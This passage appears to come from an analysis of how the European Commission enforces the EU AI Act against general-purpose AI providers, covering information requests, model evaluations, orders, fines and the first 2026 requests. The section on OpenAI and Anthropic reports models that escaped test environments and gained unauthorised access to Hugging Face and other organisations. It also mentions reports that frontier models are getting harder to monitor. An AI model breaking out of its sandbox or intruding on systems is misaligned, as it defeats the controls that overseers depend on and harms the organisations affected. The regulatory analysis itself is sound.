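| Article 93 | Order compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate; risk reduction also requires an evaluation | None |
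| Article 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to reply | None |

The Commission doesn't have to follow the order of the table. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act without ever testing the provider's model.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, but the Act doesn't say how long that deadline must be. The provider or its authorised representative must answer. Lawyers may reply for a client, but the client remains responsible for any errors.

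It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for not replying to a request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler founded Prighter, DeepSeek's GDPR representative, which also acts for GPAI providers. In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered and can be punished for silence only after a formal decision. The Commission does, however, penalise incomplete replies. Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request* describes a €172,000 fine in September 2025 on Eurofield, a synthetic turf company, and its parent at the time.

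The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Article 101, in the text published by the European Commission, allows a fine on any provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91, and Article 91 provides for only one kind of request. On this wording, the Commission can fine a provider for not answering its first letter. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, likewise told The Next Web that refusing an information request is "finable on its own".

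Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a gentler procedure, in which a company that doesn't answer risks a fine for silence only after the Commission sends a second request. The Commission doesn't seem to have stated its own position, but it has good reasons to send a second request. A provider fined after the first could argue that the Commission had called the request "simple", which means voluntary in competition law. It could also argue that the only fines Article 91 requires the request to mention are those for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A second request that expressly warned of a fine for silence would answer both arguments.

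### Testing a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, when a provider's answers are insufficient to judge compliance or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office, can prompt an investigation into systemic risks.

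Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission also ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. An evaluator with API access can send prompts and read the replies, but one with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what it can do without them.

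The Commission must set out the technical means and the deadline in a decision, and may specify how fast the connection has to be. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, because a provider that learned which tests the evaluators run could prepare its next model for them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must first consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or with any other AI provider, during at least the previous 12 months. This check protects independence but could rule out some of the best candidates, since people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

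None of this lets officials enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The provider has to grant access, and if it refuses, the Commission's remedy is a fine. Even so, the Commission is in a considerably stronger position than before. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, The Next Web reports. While the EU was waiting, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began, according to the IAPP.

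### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a provider, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. It can also demand steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also targets copies that customers already have.

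The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider had tested its model poorly, the Commission could not simply order it to comply. It would have to evaluate the model first, or fine the provider for the breach. Restricting the model would in principle be quicker, because Article 93 sets no special condition for it, but a court would probably expect strong reasons for taking a widely used model off the market before anyone had examined it.

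Cases may end in a settlement instead. The provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies can offer changes to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

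The implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. This power may not survive a legal challenge, because the Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could try to treat the interim measure as a measure under Article 93.

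### How a case leads to a fine

The Commission can use all the powers above without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and the implementing regulation then sets the procedure.

1. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings.
2. The provider can now ask to see the file, which it could not do earlier. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but may not share it with their client.
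3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It must write in an official EU language and translate any evidence that is in another language. For a developer in Hangzhou with engineering records in Chinese, translation could take up much of the three weeks, though it can ask for more time.
4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case, for instance if the provider's information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading.

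The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the end of the conduct. Every request for information or model access restarts that period. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent a request exactly two years later, it could impose a fine until September 2033. Further requests could extend this to September 2036 at most, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too. The extra time is of limited use against a company with no assets in Europe to seize.

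The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

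The same maximum applies whether a provider neglected its safety duties or only ignored a request. Relative to turnover, the maximum is highest for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, because Article 101 lacks the lower maximum that Article 99 gives small and medium-sized firms. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement. For the largest companies, the maximum percentage is lower than under comparable EU laws, which Christoph gives as 4% for the GDPR and 6% for the Digital Services Act. On Christoph's figures, the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would still exceed €9 billion. Article 101 doesn't specify whether a parent company's turnover counts, so a provider within a larger group might contest its inclusion.

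Article 101 expressly empowers the Commission to impose only fines, although daily penalties would be well suited to a provider that keeps refusing to answer. The article does refer to a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation gives time limits for such payments. Unless a court interprets the Commission's power broadly enough to include them, the Commission would have to fine the provider again for each new refusal.

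A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over it. This means the judges can check whether the decision was lawful and also cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission has not published the companies' names, so it is unknown whether any Chinese developer received one.

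More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission thus began with omissions that are easy to prove, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked how they protect their models, physically and against cyberattacks, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Constantin reports, Virkkunen added that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Some providers received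 no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

Two disclosures in July 2026 prompted the question about breaking out. OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address, and these incidents arguably involved both.

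OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, which Euronews revealed on 14 October. The Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a news report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the summer's events, and the answers could matter for every developer of such models.

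Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Both accounts can be true, since a regulator can prepare a case while it reads the replies. No proceedings had opened as of 6 December.

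Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would have to show that the Act's exemption for testing before release does not apply, and lawyers dispute the exemption's scope. It would have an easier case against a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped.

Opening proceedings would not by itself establish a breach, and a fine would probably take much longer. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Its rules for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they changed how platforms behaved because companies saw that the Commission was prepared to investigate them.

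### Is the AI Office too small or too passive?

In spring 2026 about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In July The Next Web reported that the unit using the new powers had 36 people. That is a small staff to judge the safety work of every frontier developer on the EU market, and the Digital Omnibus has also given the Office many AI systems to supervise. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030.

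The Scientific Panel can help the Office by warning it about risks, asking the Commission to request information and supplying experts for evaluations. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the EU was expanding its staff in July, as Fortune (2026) reported. New channels for complaints and whistleblowers may be just as useful. An employee in California who knows that a safety report is false can now tell the Office in confidence. Learning about it this way takes the Office far less effort than discovering it through tests.

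Some critics think the Office's main problem is timidity. Brando Benifei, who was responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In an open letter, three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, ask EU leaders to make sure that the information requests are followed by evaluations and then, if necessary, by removal from the market and fines. The groups also object, Uuk reports, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

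The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. This is sensible for a small office, because a meeting takes less work than a formal case, and engineers can often explain an unfamiliar safety method better in conversation than in written answers that lawyers have checked. Dialogue can also produce binding commitments without years of litigation. Christoph warns that vague assurances would instead show providers that the Office wants to avoid a confrontation.

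Experience so far suggests that dialogue works poorly without a threat behind it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary the Act requires. Access to Mythos took months, and the papers OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the break-ins were not enough. But until August the Office could only ask for information, and it sent formal requests within three weeks of gaining the power to do so, so the charge of passivity is unfair as far as those requests go.

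When it comes to evaluations, the Commission still appears to rely on what the companies tell it, four months after gaining its powers. If OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they have repaired their test environments, officials can check the description for gaps, but someone has to test the models to find out whether they can still get out.
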